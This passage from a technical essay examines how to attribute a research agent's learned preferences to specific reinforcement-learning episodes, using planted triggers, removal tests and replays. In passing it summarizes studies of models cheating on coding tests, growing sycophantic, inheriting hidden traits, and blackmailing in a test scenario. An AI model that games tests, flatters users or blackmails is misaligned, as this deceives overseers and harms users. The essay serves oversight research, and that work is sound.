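| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Best possible with one gradient per step | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

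The first three methods scored more than four times chance, but ranking by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, did better in two of the three runs. This is because all four rankings mostly separated early episodes, those from the first 200 steps, from later ones. Between 43% and 47% of the early episodes had received the bonus, so picking early episodes at random would score about 0.45. When Nautiyal ranked only the early episodes, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance.

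The methods could hardly have done better, because all 16 episodes in a step shared one gradient and so received the same score. Using the same shortcut in the nanoGPT run would give all 128 proposals in an epoch the same score.

### Why gradient size follows the bonus

GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that one response in a group of four earns the bonus of 8 and the others earn 0. The advantages are 1.73 for the rewarded response and −0.58 for each of the others. A bonus of 0.08 would give exactly the same advantages. In any group of $G$ responses with unequal rewards, the squared advantages add up to the same total:

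$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \text{mean}(r))^2}{\text{std}(r)^2} = G$$

A step's gradient therefore tends to be large when many of its groups have unequal rewards, and it is zero when none do. The bonus made rewards unequal, so the steps that contained it had large gradients regardless of what the model was learning from them. A related problem occurs with fixed data, where examples with a high loss can dominate attribution scores.

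The nanoGPT run has one group per epoch, and the rewards within each group always vary, so gradient size would not single out epochs in this way. But within a group, gradient size depends partly on the size of the advantage, which is usually largest for crashes, so ranking episodes by gradient size would tend to put crashes first. If an attribution method also ranks crashes first, the analyst would need to show that its ranking reflects more than gradient size.

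### Scoring single responses

Testing single episodes takes a separate gradient for each one, but the training logs contained only hashes, short codes from which the text can't be recovered. Nautiyal therefore had the model write new groups of responses after 100 steps of GRPO. Nautiyal also replaced the question of which episodes had taught the model the word with an easier one, whether a score ranks responses that contain QZXBT above responses in the same group that don't. The result is the share of pairs, one response with the word and one without, that the score puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and a simple text search gives 1.

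Before any correction, most gradient scores beat guessing, but so did fluency, the average log-probability the model assigns to a response's tokens. In the third run, fluency scored 0.724, gradient size 0.721 and gradient direction 0.669.

Fluency does so well because the model had almost finished learning the word. Between 82% and 93% of its responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for this model and consisted of less probable tokens. Any score that depends on a response's probability can therefore separate responses with the word from those without it, even if the score reflects nothing about the word itself. Consistent with this explanation, fluency was least informative in the run where the most responses lacked the word. The same problem would arise with the nanoGPT agent at epoch 68, when only nine of its 128 proposals were about something other than its two favourite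 ideas.

Nautiyal then corrected for fluency by fitting a straight line within each group and keeping only the part of each score that the line didn't predict. The target came from pairs of sentences that were identical except that one contained QZXBT and the other an ordinary word. The results were inconsistent:

| Run | Gradient direction | Gradient direction, fresh responses | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
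| 1 | 0.486 | 0.446 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.526 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | not tested | 0.737 |

Gradient direction and gradient size each beat guessing in two runs, but not the same two. Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction would have to clearly beat both guessing and gradient size, and it did not do so in any run.

In the second run, the first set of responses gave 0.624, with a 95% interval from 0.548 to 0.700. A fresh set from the same saved model gave 0.526, which is outside that interval and close to chance. The interval was too narrow because it reflected only the variation within one set of responses. A researcher with only one run and one set of responses could have reported either success or failure in good faith.

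### Targets and tokens

The most consistent positive result came from looking at single tokens instead of whole responses. Nautiyal took the gradient for the tokens of QZXBT and compared its direction with two targets. One was the gradient for QZXBT where it occurred in the model's real responses. The other was the gradient for QZXBT when Nautiyal placed it at the very start of a reply. The cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, came out as follows:

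| Target | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word in real responses | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| The word at the start of a reply | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

The second target fails because a token's gradient depends on the text before it. In the sum $\sum_t \delta_t a_t^\top$ from earlier, the activations $a_t$ represent the token's whole context, so the same word can have gradients that point in different directions in the middle of a sentence and at the start of a reply. In the third run, the badly placed target pointed slightly the wrong way, so the method could have scored episodes that taught the word as opposing it. For a research agent, a hand-written sentence such as "I would replace RMSNorm with LayerNorm" could be just as misleading. Taking the target from proposals the agent wrote in response to its usual prompt would be safer.

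Whole responses may have done so badly because the gradients of their other tokens drowned out those of QZXBT. Long research episodes carry the same risk. The token-level result is worth following up but is not yet a working method, as Nautiyal also says. The test compared gradients for the same word in similar contexts, and it did not rank any episodes. The trigger is also unusually easy to locate, whereas a preference for simple experiments could involve most of a proposal.

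Scoring every token need not take much compute. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that uses gradients with respect to a model's internal activations, not its weights. It can score all the tokens in a training example with one backward pass, the computation that produces gradients. The paper's planted behaviours included false facts and hidden triggers in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the models learned them from a fixed dataset.

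### How much weight the study can bear

Nautiyal, an independent researcher working alone, used one small model, one planted word and one algorithm. The failure to rank single responses applies only to gradient direction, because Nautiyal did not test TRAK or TracIn at that level with the fluency correction. The study also left out estimates that follow an episode's effect through later updates. Because the responses were new, it didn't directly test whether the methods could pick out the original episodes that had earned a bonus, although it did show that they had trouble with an easier task.

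The answer key is probably incomplete as well. In the group of four above, the three responses without a bonus have negative advantages. If they don't contain QZXBT, training on them makes responses without the word less likely, and so makes the word more likely. A method that gave these episodes some credit could be right, but Nautiyal's grading would count it as wrong. Retraining with random other episodes removed had no effect, which suggests that episodes like these three contributed little, but only a few of the removed episodes would have come from groups like this one.

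Gradient size alone still explains the apparent success at the level of steps. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a promising attribution can be an artefact than that attribution cannot work in reinforcement learning.

### Other tests with a known cause

Planted causes are easier to find in a reward model, a separate model that learns from human judgments which responses to reward. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared. They reversed 6.56% of the judgments to favour longer responses in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour flattering ones in another. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model and ranked the judgments by influence.

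In a random pair of one reversed and one untouched judgment, the influence function ranked the reversed one as more harmful 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. The other scoring methods tested reached about 60%. When reversed judgments are rare, even a method with an 80% rate ranks many untouched judgments near the top. If the scores of reversed and untouched judgments follow normal distributions with the same spread, only about a third of the 984 top-ranked judgments would be reversed at that rate.

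As few as 50 well-chosen comparisons were enough to define the target, but the rate for length fell from 80% to 62% when Min and colleagues took the comparisons from a different dataset. They also compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,536, so a gradient can keep a useful signal at that size. But the judgments were a fixed dataset, so the model had no influence on what it learned from next.

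In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded how cheating spread during 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with known loopholes. In one version, the model could earn full reward by writing a test function that its faulty code would pass. They then fitted a simulator that tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a cheat and any other response on each problem. The simulator estimates how reinforcing one behaviour on one problem changes the probabilities on all the others. At each step it draws new responses from the changed probabilities, so it includes the shift in later data that a replay leaves out.

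After being fitted to ten runs of a smaller model, the simulator predicted the step at which half of the responses would be cheats with a typical error of 11.3%. Predicting five real runs from five others with the same settings gave an error of 23.5%, another sign of how much training varies by chance. The simulator also ranks problems by how strongly cheating on one spreads to the rest. The real training runs tested orderings of the problems that the simulator had favoured, but they didn't test this ranking, so it is unknown whether removing the top-ranked problems would stop the cheating. A similar simulator for a research agent could track families of ideas instead of cheats. It might show which kind of experiment spreads a preference, but it wouldn't identify the individual experiment responsible.

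In older forms of reinforcement learning, researchers have checked attributions by intervening without planting anything. Hiraoka and colleagues deleted the estimated influence of harmful experiences from underperforming agents, which then did significantly better. *D'BEAST* could provide known answers for testing other methods, because its replays are exact. Its results also show that an explanation can easily be incomplete, because the bad experiences were not always the only cause of the driver's choices. For 26 of those choices, the driver had also taken the alternative in the same situation without any penalty, and removing these experiences changed the choice in six cases.

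### A planted liking for one technique

Nautiyal ends with a checklist, which recommends that attribution studies in reinforcement learning compare with gradient size and with fluency, check that a good score is possible, use the whole gradient, build the target where the behaviour occurs, and repeat everything over several runs and samples. A test for research preferences in an agent like the one in the nanoGPT run could follow the same checklist.

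The planted technique should run reliably and make no real difference to the results, so that the agent has no good reason to favour it. It should also be something the agent already proposes about, say, 5% of the time, such as a particular activation function. Then the agent doesn't need supervised examples to start proposing it, which could themselves cause part of the preference. At that rate, a group of 128 would contain about six proposals of the technique. For the first ten epochs, a random half of these would receive a bonus. The other half are useful for comparison because they propose the same technique but receive no bonus.

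The bonus has to be large enough to be noticeable against the variation in reward that crashes cause. In the nanoGPT run, the average reward began at 0.194. If a working experiment earns about 0.307, then roughly 37% of the experiments failed, and the standard deviation was about 0.15. A bonus of 0.011, the size of the best real improvement, would raise a working experiment's advantage by only 0.07, while a bonus of 0.15 would raise it from about 0.8 to 1.8.

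The first thing to establish is whether the rewarded episodes cause the preference. This takes four kinds of run, in all of which the agent gathers new data:

1. Training with the bonus.
2. Training without any bonus, because a reliable technique may become more common anyway.
3. Training with the bonus but skipping the updates from the rewarded episodes.
4. Training with the bonus but skipping equally many other updates with gradients of similar size.

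The fourth kind avoids a weakness that *D'BEAST* acknowledges in its results. *D'BEAST* removed between 14% and 32% of the updates in each stage of training but did not remove the same number of ordinary updates for comparison, so part of the effect may come from the number of updates removed rather than their content.

If runs vary as much as Nautiyal's did, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a drop of 30 points would be twice its standard error with eight runs of each kind. Doing all 32 runs with full nanoGPT experiments would take too much compute to be feasible. If each experiment took one minute on one GPU, the experiments for all 32 runs would take about 4,600 GPU-hours, which is about a sixth of the GPU-hours for the experiments in a single original run. Training the agent would take additional compute.

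Only if the preference falls in the third kind of run and not in the fourth is there a known cause to look for. The developers would have saved each episode's full text, advantage and gradient at the time of training, so nobody would have to generate substitutes. The target would compare the agent's own proposals for the planted technique with its proposals for rivals, preferably from an epoch when both are still common. Each attribution method would then have to rank the rewarded episodes above the rest of their group, and do so more reliably than some very simple rankings:

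| Ranking | Share of its top picks that had the bonus |
|---|---|
| Random order | 2% |
| Proposals that mention the technique | 50% |
| Proposals that mention the technique, highest advantage first | close to 100% |

The last row is a problem for any test like this, including Nautiyal's, where a text search combined with the advantage nearly reproduced the answer key. Attribution can at best match a method that takes a few lines of code. Such a test can expose a method that doesn't work. To show that attribution adds something, the experimenters would also have to plant a liking for the technique without rewarding it, for example by lowering the rewards for competing techniques.

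Replays can help with the incomplete answer key. The developers could replay training with random tenths of the recorded episodes left out and compute the LDS, which gives credit for any episode that matters, whether or not it had a bonus. Removing episodes one at a time would probably not work, because Liu and colleagues found that the effect of a single record was often negligible compared with the variation between retraining runs.

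## What if a preference comes from many episodes, or from episodes that do not show it?

In the test with a planted technique, the preference comes from a small, known set of about 30 rewarded episodes. A real preference could instead come from thousands of episodes that each contribute slightly, or from episodes that never mention the favoured idea. An attribution method ranks episodes in all these cases, so an overseer also has to check whether the top-ranked episodes contributed much more than the rest.

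The log-odds of the two favourite ideas rose by 2.99 over the nanoGPT run. The following estimates assume that the episodes' effects are additive and that the later data stays fixed. If 87 episodes, or 1% of the total, supplied half of this rise, skipping them would lower the two ideas' final share from 93% to about 75%. If every episode contributed equally, skipping 87 would lower the share only from 93.0% to 92.8%, and lowering it to 75% would require skipping half of all the episodes.

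If the episodes contribute equally, their ranking reflects only estimation error. The top episodes could still look convincing, because many of them would be successful LayerNorm experiments. The scores might still be useful when added up, for example to compare all crashes with all successes, but they could not show that any one episode mattered more than the others.

### Matching activations instead of gradients

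Comparing a model's internal activations can identify the training examples responsible for a behavior without using gradients. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri describe such a method in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). They applied it to Olmo 2, an open model that began complying with certain harmful requests during direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

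The method works as follows:

1. Find prompts on which the model's behaviour changed, and take one response from before DPO and one from after. Xiao and Aranguri used 150 prompts.
2. Feed both responses through the earlier model, average the activations at one layer over all the tokens, and subtract the "before" average from the "after" average. The mean of these differences over all prompts is the behaviour vector, $v$.
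3. For each training pair, do the same with the preferred and the rejected response. This gives a vector $d_i$.
4. Rank the pairs by the cosine between $v$ and $d_i$.

They then changed the training data, repeated DPO and measured the harmful responses again:

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
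| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

With 30,000 pairs removed, the method did better than an AI judge and a gradient-based method, but both did better than it for the smallest removals. Scoring all 378,000 pairs took about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for the gradient-based method. Kowal and colleagues partly explain why such a simple method can work by showing that simple probe-based scores are first-order approximations of their own influence scores for a concept.

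Retraining makes this good causal evidence about the 30,000 pairs as a group. It doesn't show that each pair mattered, or that only one set of pairs was responsible. When Goodfire used different rankings to choose which four source models to drop, it got a different four each time.

Nautiyal, Xiao and Aranguri's experiments covered only DPO, and they describe the extension to reinforcement learning from human feedback as untested. For the nanoGPT agent, the behaviour vector could be the difference between its proposals at epoch 68 and at epoch 0. An episode is not paired with a rejected response, but one could take the difference between its activations and the group's average, and multiply it by the advantage. A competing episode that crashed would then score positively if that difference pointed away from the behaviour vector, because its advantage is negative. It is an open question whether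 such scores would predict the results of retraining.

### Sycophancy spread across a dataset

The same method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, pushed back on correct answers and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO.

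Almost nothing in the training pairs looked like the cause. Only 4% were conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in 11 of these, and the model did not give up a correct answer in any of the 11. The preferred responses agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% vs. 6.4%).

Removing the 60,000 top-ranked pairs, out of about 260,000, did not reduce sycophancy. Blank and colleagues also trained models on random samples of different sizes and found that about 75,000 pairs were needed to reach the full effect. They conclude that one could discard over 70% of the dataset without changing the behaviour. Removing any particular example, or any particular thousand, would therefore not reduce sycophancy.

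Yet the cause was easy to see from which models had written the responses. In almost half of the pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written the preferred response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on new pairs from these two models produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training on the same pairs with the labels reversed produced a rate of 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy rates.

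Training only on the preferred responses, without the contrast, produced less than half of the increase. GRPO also contrasts responses, so a slight but consistent difference between proposals that run and proposals that crash could also build up over thousands of episodes. This is an inference, because Blank and colleagues tested only objectives for preference data. In Olmo 3's later stage of reinforcement learning, the sycophancy rate stayed about the same.

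*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes how much preference data matters for sycophancy in general. On three other tests, it finds that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that the preference stage often adds little. The disagreement may be partly due to differences in the behaviours and datasets studied. In Blank and colleagues' own tests of another model, Tülu 3, the original DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy. It therefore makes sense to measure a behaviour before and after each training stage, and only then to search a particular stage for the examples responsible.

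### When filtering fails

If removing the top-ranked examples has no effect, the behaviour may come from many examples, or the ranking may be bad. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), tried to distinguish these explanations. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that this strengthened, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with an AI judge, probes, other activation-based scores and EK-FAC, removed the top 10% and retrained. This generally reduced the behaviours no more than removing random examples did, except for refusing harmful requests.

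To check the rankings themselves, the researchers mixed equal amounts of harmful and harmless data and used each method to choose half of the mixture to remove. The AI judge's half contained 97% of the harmful examples and EK-FAC's contained 71%, compared with 50% for random removal. At least some of the methods could therefore find a concentrated cause when there was one.

Rosser and Lee also trained the model only on coding problems, and most of the seven behaviours still appeared. Their best guess is that the model had already learned to act as an assistant in earlier training, and that almost any of the new data would bring out this role and the habits that came with it. The nanoGPT agent's habit was also partly in place before it trained on its episodes. If any large set of successful episodes would have strengthened the habit, no particular set was necessary.

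### Similar content is weak evidence

An example can strongly express a trait without having taught it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of flawed answers makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into more interpretable features, to find features that this training amplified. Several resembled personas, such as a manipulator or a villain.

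Their evidence that these features affect behaviour is causal. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made up to 62% of its responses misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned some of those models to near-normal behaviour. But the evidence linking the features to training documents is only correlational. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each feature, and many of the top documents were about villains, domination or manipulation. The documents came from a public substitute for the models' real training data, which is secret. The ranking also can't show whether such documents created a feature or merely activate it.

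Further training on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. Training on model-written question-and-answer pairs based on those documents led to misaligned answers in up to about 10% of responses, compared with about 4% for pairs based on random documents in the same setting. Both the content and its format therefore seem to matter.

The nanoGPT run has an extreme example of the same problem. Almost all the proposals in the last group were for LayerNorm or checkpoint averaging, so they would rank near the top of any list based on similarity to the preference. But none of that group's episodes had been used in training, so they cannot have contributed to the result.

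### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Some training data shows no sign of the trait it teaches. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on these numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurred with other traits, and with code and written reasoning instead of numbers, even after the researchers filtered out any reference to the trait. Neither AI classifiers nor the researchers, reading the data themselves, could reliably detect the traits.

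The two models had to share a base model, which suggests that the signal lies in patterns specific to that model. Cloud and colleagues also proved that when the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

Gradient-based methods can sometimes find examples like these, which keyword search can't. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on three models and several animals. For a preference for dogs in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 30% of number sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest were enough to produce the full effect. The ranking was much less useful for elephants. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, rankings of whole sequences were close to useless for every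 animal except dogs.

EK-FAC did better on single tokens than on whole sequences. In the dog experiment, training on the top 10% of tokens had about the same effect as training on all of them. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that averaging over a sequence loses part of a signal carried by a few scattered tokens. They could not explain why a method worked for one combination of model and animal and failed for another. The top-ranked sequences contain only numbers whether or not the method worked, so the only way to check the ranking is to retrain the model.

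Traits can also pass between models that started from different weights. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash learned from answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro and picked up the habit of doubting that the year is really 2026. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date. The habit disappeared when the researchers replaced those answers with ones from other models, but remained when they deleted the prompts instead. They suggest that related examples make up for the deleted ones, whereas replacements actively teach something else.

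Google DeepMind considers ordinary attribution a poor fit when any sufficiently large subset of the data would cause the behaviour, because attribution usually estimates the effect of removing a few examples. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda make a similar point in *GhostBusters* (2026) about traits that a student model inherits from its teacher. An AI judge can work well when the documents plainly show the behaviour, but attribution becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. They report a method that can identify a planted trait without a description of it, but identifying the trait does not show which documents carry it.

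### Training on one's own output

The nanoGPT agent learned from its own proposals, so one question is whether it could have taught itself a preference subliminally. None of these experiments tested this with reinforcement learning. The closest comparison is a control in Cloud and colleagues' study, in which a student learned from numbers that its own initial model wrote without any prompt about animals. Students of animal-loving teachers preferred their teacher's animal more strongly than this control did.

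In theory, a model can't inherit anything from itself if all its outputs count equally. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so for responses $o$ sampled from the current model, the gradients of the log-probability average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(o)\right] = 0$$

GRPO weights each response by its advantage, $A$. To first order, the average push on a target $f$ is then proportional to a covariance:

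$$\mathbb{E}\left[A\, \nabla f \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o)\right] = \text{Cov}\left(A,\; \nabla f \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o)\right)$$

An episode on an unrelated project may still push the agent towards LayerNorm, because what the agent learns there changes weights that also affect its choice of LayerNorm. On average, such pushes cancel out unless they correlate with reward. For example, if a cautious style of writing code succeeds more often and has a gradient that overlaps with LayerNorm's, successes on any project would strengthen the preference, and nothing in the text of those episodes would show it. In a finite group of episodes, the pushes also don't cancel exactly, which adds some random drift.

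This argument applies only when the agent learns from what its current version has just written. Suppose a developer took the final agent's successful episodes, deleted everything about LayerNorm and checkpoint averaging, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-30B on the rest. The fresh copy could well inherit the preference, because this setup closely resembles Cloud and colleagues' experiments, in which a teacher with a preference produced filtered data for a student from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Even if that is correct, the risk is still relevant here, because Si and colleagues probably trained their agent with LoRA.

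### How failures create a preference

Crashes are a more ordinary way for episodes to strengthen a preference they never mention. Take a group of four proposals in which two complex ideas crash, earning 0, and two simple ones earn 0.30 and 0.31. The mean reward is 0.1525 and the standard deviation is 0.1525, so the advantages are:

| Proposal | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, crashed | 0 | −1.00 |
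| Complex, crashed | 0 | −1.00 |
| Simple | 0.30 | +0.97 |
| Simple | 0.31 | +1.03 |

The idea that scored 0.30 did worse than the unmodified code, but training reinforces it almost as strongly as the better idea, only because the other two ideas crashed.

To see what each episode contributes, let a single number, the log-odds of proposing a simple idea, control the agent's choice, and let both kinds start out equally likely. The average push on this number, before multiplying by the learning rate, is 0.50. If we delete episodes and recompute the advantages of those that remain, the push changes as follows:

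| Deleted from the group | Push towards simple ideas |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| One crash | 0.47 |
| One success | 0.47 |
| Both crashes | 0 |
| Both successes | 0 |

Leave-one-out therefore attributes about 6% of the effect to each episode, but deleting either pair eliminates it. Without the crashes, the two simple ideas compete only with each other, and without the successes, all the rewards are equal and there is nothing to learn. The preference comes from the contrast between the pairs, which no single episode contains.

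For a larger group in which a share $p$ of the proposals is simple, the push is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{\bar r_{\text{simple}} - \bar r_{\text{complex}}}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward for each kind, crashes included. Suppose that simple ideas fail 10% of the time and otherwise match the unmodified code. Their average reward is then about 0.276. Suppose also that every complex idea that runs matches the best result in the whole study, a reward of 0.318. Training would still favour simple ideas unless complex ones failed less than about 13% of the time.

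Whether an idea fails also depends on which model writes the code. In a separate test on nanoGPT, Si and colleagues found that 90% of Claude-4.5-Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when the same model implemented them, but only 78% did when GPT-5 implemented them. In the example above, raising the failure rate from 10% to 22% would be enough to make training discourage the complex ideas. A research preference can therefore come partly from the model that implements the ideas, even if training never changed that model.

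This mechanism could explain why the agent converged on simple ideas, but that is an inference, because Si and colleagues did not repeat the training with a different reward for failures.

### Choosing the unit

An example's effect also depends on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that examples with little effect on their own could teach a model a hidden behaviour once harmless, contrasting examples joined them. Sometimes a unit larger than the episode is therefore the better thing to score:

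| Unit | What to change | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | Skip one update | A rare event, such as a lucky result that nothing else repeated |
| Group | Skip all updates from one epoch | A contrast that arose at a particular time |
| Cluster of similar experiments | Skip or replace all of them | Many interchangeable episodes |
| Reward rule | Rescore every affected episode | A bias that recurs in every group |

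Removing a cluster is as ambiguous as removing one episode. In the group of four, skipping the updates from both crashes but keeping the other episodes' advantages unchanged leaves a push of 0.25, whereas deleting the crashes and recomputing the advantages leaves no push.

Changing the reward rule affects so many episodes that it will almost certainly change the agent in some way. A fair test needs a comparison, such as a rule that changes the rewards of successful experiments by a similar amount but still gives failures 0. If the preference for simple ideas weakens only when failures get a higher reward, the way the rule treats failures explains the preference better than any list of crashes.

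It makes sense to start with the largest units and move to smaller ones only if the effect is uneven. For the nanoGPT run, that would mean replaying it first with rescored failures, then without each cluster in turn. If removing a cluster weakens the preference, but removing any random tenth of it has about the same small effect, the cluster is the right place to stop, because its episodes are interchangeable and ranking them would be arbitrary.

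## What could an overseer do with an attribution, and what are the alternatives?

Suppose an overseer has found the episodes or clusters that most influenced the agent's preference for LayerNorm. The overseer could use this to decide how seriously to take the agent's proposals, which experiments to repeat, which episodes to leave out when retraining the agent, and how to score future experiments. Some of these decisions need a more accurate attribution than others, because some mistakes are much easier to catch.

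### A buggy or lucky experiment

The most obvious use is to find a preference that rests on a bad result. In some experiments from the early development of Si and colleagues' system, a leak gave the small model access to the text it had to predict. Suppose one of these experiments had been in the first group and reached a loss of 1, for a reward of 1. Its advantage would have been about 4.8, compared with about 0.65 for an ordinary working experiment in the same group. Repeating the experiment would not expose this kind of error, because the leak would be there every time. Someone has to read the code or evaluate the result in a way that makes leaks impossible.

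Repeating an experiment exposes lucky results, which are common when many proposals are tested. If 128 proposals were all equally good, chance alone would still put the best result about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

For both problems, the attribution only has to produce a shortlist. Checking an experiment takes 3.3 GPU-hours, so a false alarm wastes little compute, and the main danger is missing the episode that matters. If an episode's true influence is three standard deviations above average, and assuming a normal distribution as in the earlier table of LDS values, a shortlist with an even chance of including it would need about 1,900 episodes at an LDS of 0.25, 520 at 0.5 and 17 at 0.96. Repeating every experiment on the list once would take about 6,300, 1,700 or 57 GPU-hours, respectively.

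Sorting the log by reward would put the leaking experiment at the top without any attribution. Attribution adds an estimate of whether that experiment affected the preference.

An overseer who wants to know whether the agent is right to prefer LayerNorm can instead test LayerNorm directly. Ten runs with it and ten without would take 67 GPU-hours. Attribution is more useful when each experiment takes a lot of compute. One of the research environments in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) trains a model to write code by reinforcement learning. Experiments there took about 400 GPU-hours on average, so the same test would take about 8,000.

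### Removing episodes or changing the reward

Removing episodes doesn't require an accurate score for each one, as long as the removed episodes matter more as a group than others would. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested this on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order for each condition:

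- Removing random examples barely changed the rate.
- Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked most influential lowered it to about 40%.
- Removing the least influential examples raised it to almost 55%.

The ranking was clearly informative, but removing the top fifth of the data left most of the behaviour in place. An overseer should not expect to eliminate a research preference this way.

Their design also needs fewer runs. The difference between removing the top fifth and removing the bottom fifth was almost 15 percentage points, compared with 5 between removing the top fifth and removing a random fifth. The number of runs needed to detect a difference falls with the square of its size, so comparing the two ends of the ranking takes about a ninth as many runs.

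Other results are less encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly predicted the effects of filtering language model data. Deleting examples may also be the wrong intervention. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy trained a model on answers from Gemma 4, which blackmails in a well-known test scenario, and the trained model's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts from the 20,000 in the training data left the rate at 26%, but keeping the prompts and replacing Gemma's answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%.

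For a research agent, the equivalent of replacement is to fix the bug, rerun the experiment and train on the corrected reward. This keeps any legitimate lesson. It also leaves the group complete, so the other episodes' advantages change only because of the new reward.

Changing the reward rule requires even less detail, because the overseer only needs to know how much a whole category, such as crashes, contributed. The attribution scores for crashes can all share the same error, so a replay with rescored failures is a better basis for the decision than the sum of those scores.

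### What verification costs

The best way to verify an attribution is the removal test described earlier, which compares removing the top-ranked episodes with removing a matched set with gradients of similar size. The overseer should choose the episodes and the test prompts before seeing any results.

The compute needed depends almost entirely on whether the agent runs new experiments. In the nanoGPT run, each experiment used eight GPUs for 25 minutes, or 3.3 GPU-hours. A full recollection repeats 128 experiments in each of 69 epochs, for a total of about 29,000 GPU-hours. A replay repeats only the updates to the agent, which should take around ten GPU-hours, like the gradient computation estimated earlier.

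The table uses $2.50 per GPU-hour, as in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research judgment. A full removal test here removes the top-ranked episodes, the bottom-ranked episodes or a matched set, with 12 seeds for each.

| Check | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One replay | 10 | $25 |
| Repeating one experiment ten times | 33 | $83 |
| Replays without each of 30 clusters | 300 | $750 |
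| Full removal test by replay | 360 | $900 |
| Eight new epochs from a saved checkpoint | 3,400 | $8,500 |
| One full recollection | 29,000 | $73,000 |
| Full removal test by recollection | 1,040,000 | $2.6 million |

A removal test by replay takes about 1% as much compute as the original experiments, so there is little excuse for publishing an attribution without one. Replaying the run once without each episode would take about 87,000 GPU-hours, as much as running all the original experiments three times. A derivative like the one in *MAGIC* could address the same question in 30 to 50 GPU-hours, and a few replays could check its predictions.

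Sparse autoencoders, which Kowal and colleagues used to group training data by meaning, would be one way to form the clusters for the cluster test without reading 8,700 proposals.

Branching from a late checkpoint takes less compute than collecting all the episodes again, but it can't undo the effects of the early episodes, which are already in the weights by epoch 60. Comparing branches can instead show whether the current reward is maintaining the preference. For instance, one branch could keep the original rule and another could give crashes the reward of the unmodified code.

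If the preference does not change in either branch, the result is weak evidence, because an agent that proposes its favourites 93% of the time rarely tries anything else. In the earlier formula, the push on the preference is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the favoured share. This product is 0.25 at a share of 50% and 0.065 at 93%, so using a checkpoint from the middle of the run would make the test about four times as sensitive.

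### What to store

None of these checks is possible unless the laboratory kept the right records during training:

| Record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Every prompt and response as tokens, including reasoning and failed proposals | To recompute gradients and replay updates |
| Rewards, advantages and group membership | An episode's advantage depends on the rest of its group |
| The order of the updates | The same episodes can have different effects in another order |
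| The agent's weights at every epoch | Each gradient has to come from the version of the agent that the episode trained |
| The optimizer's running averages | Adam rescales every update |
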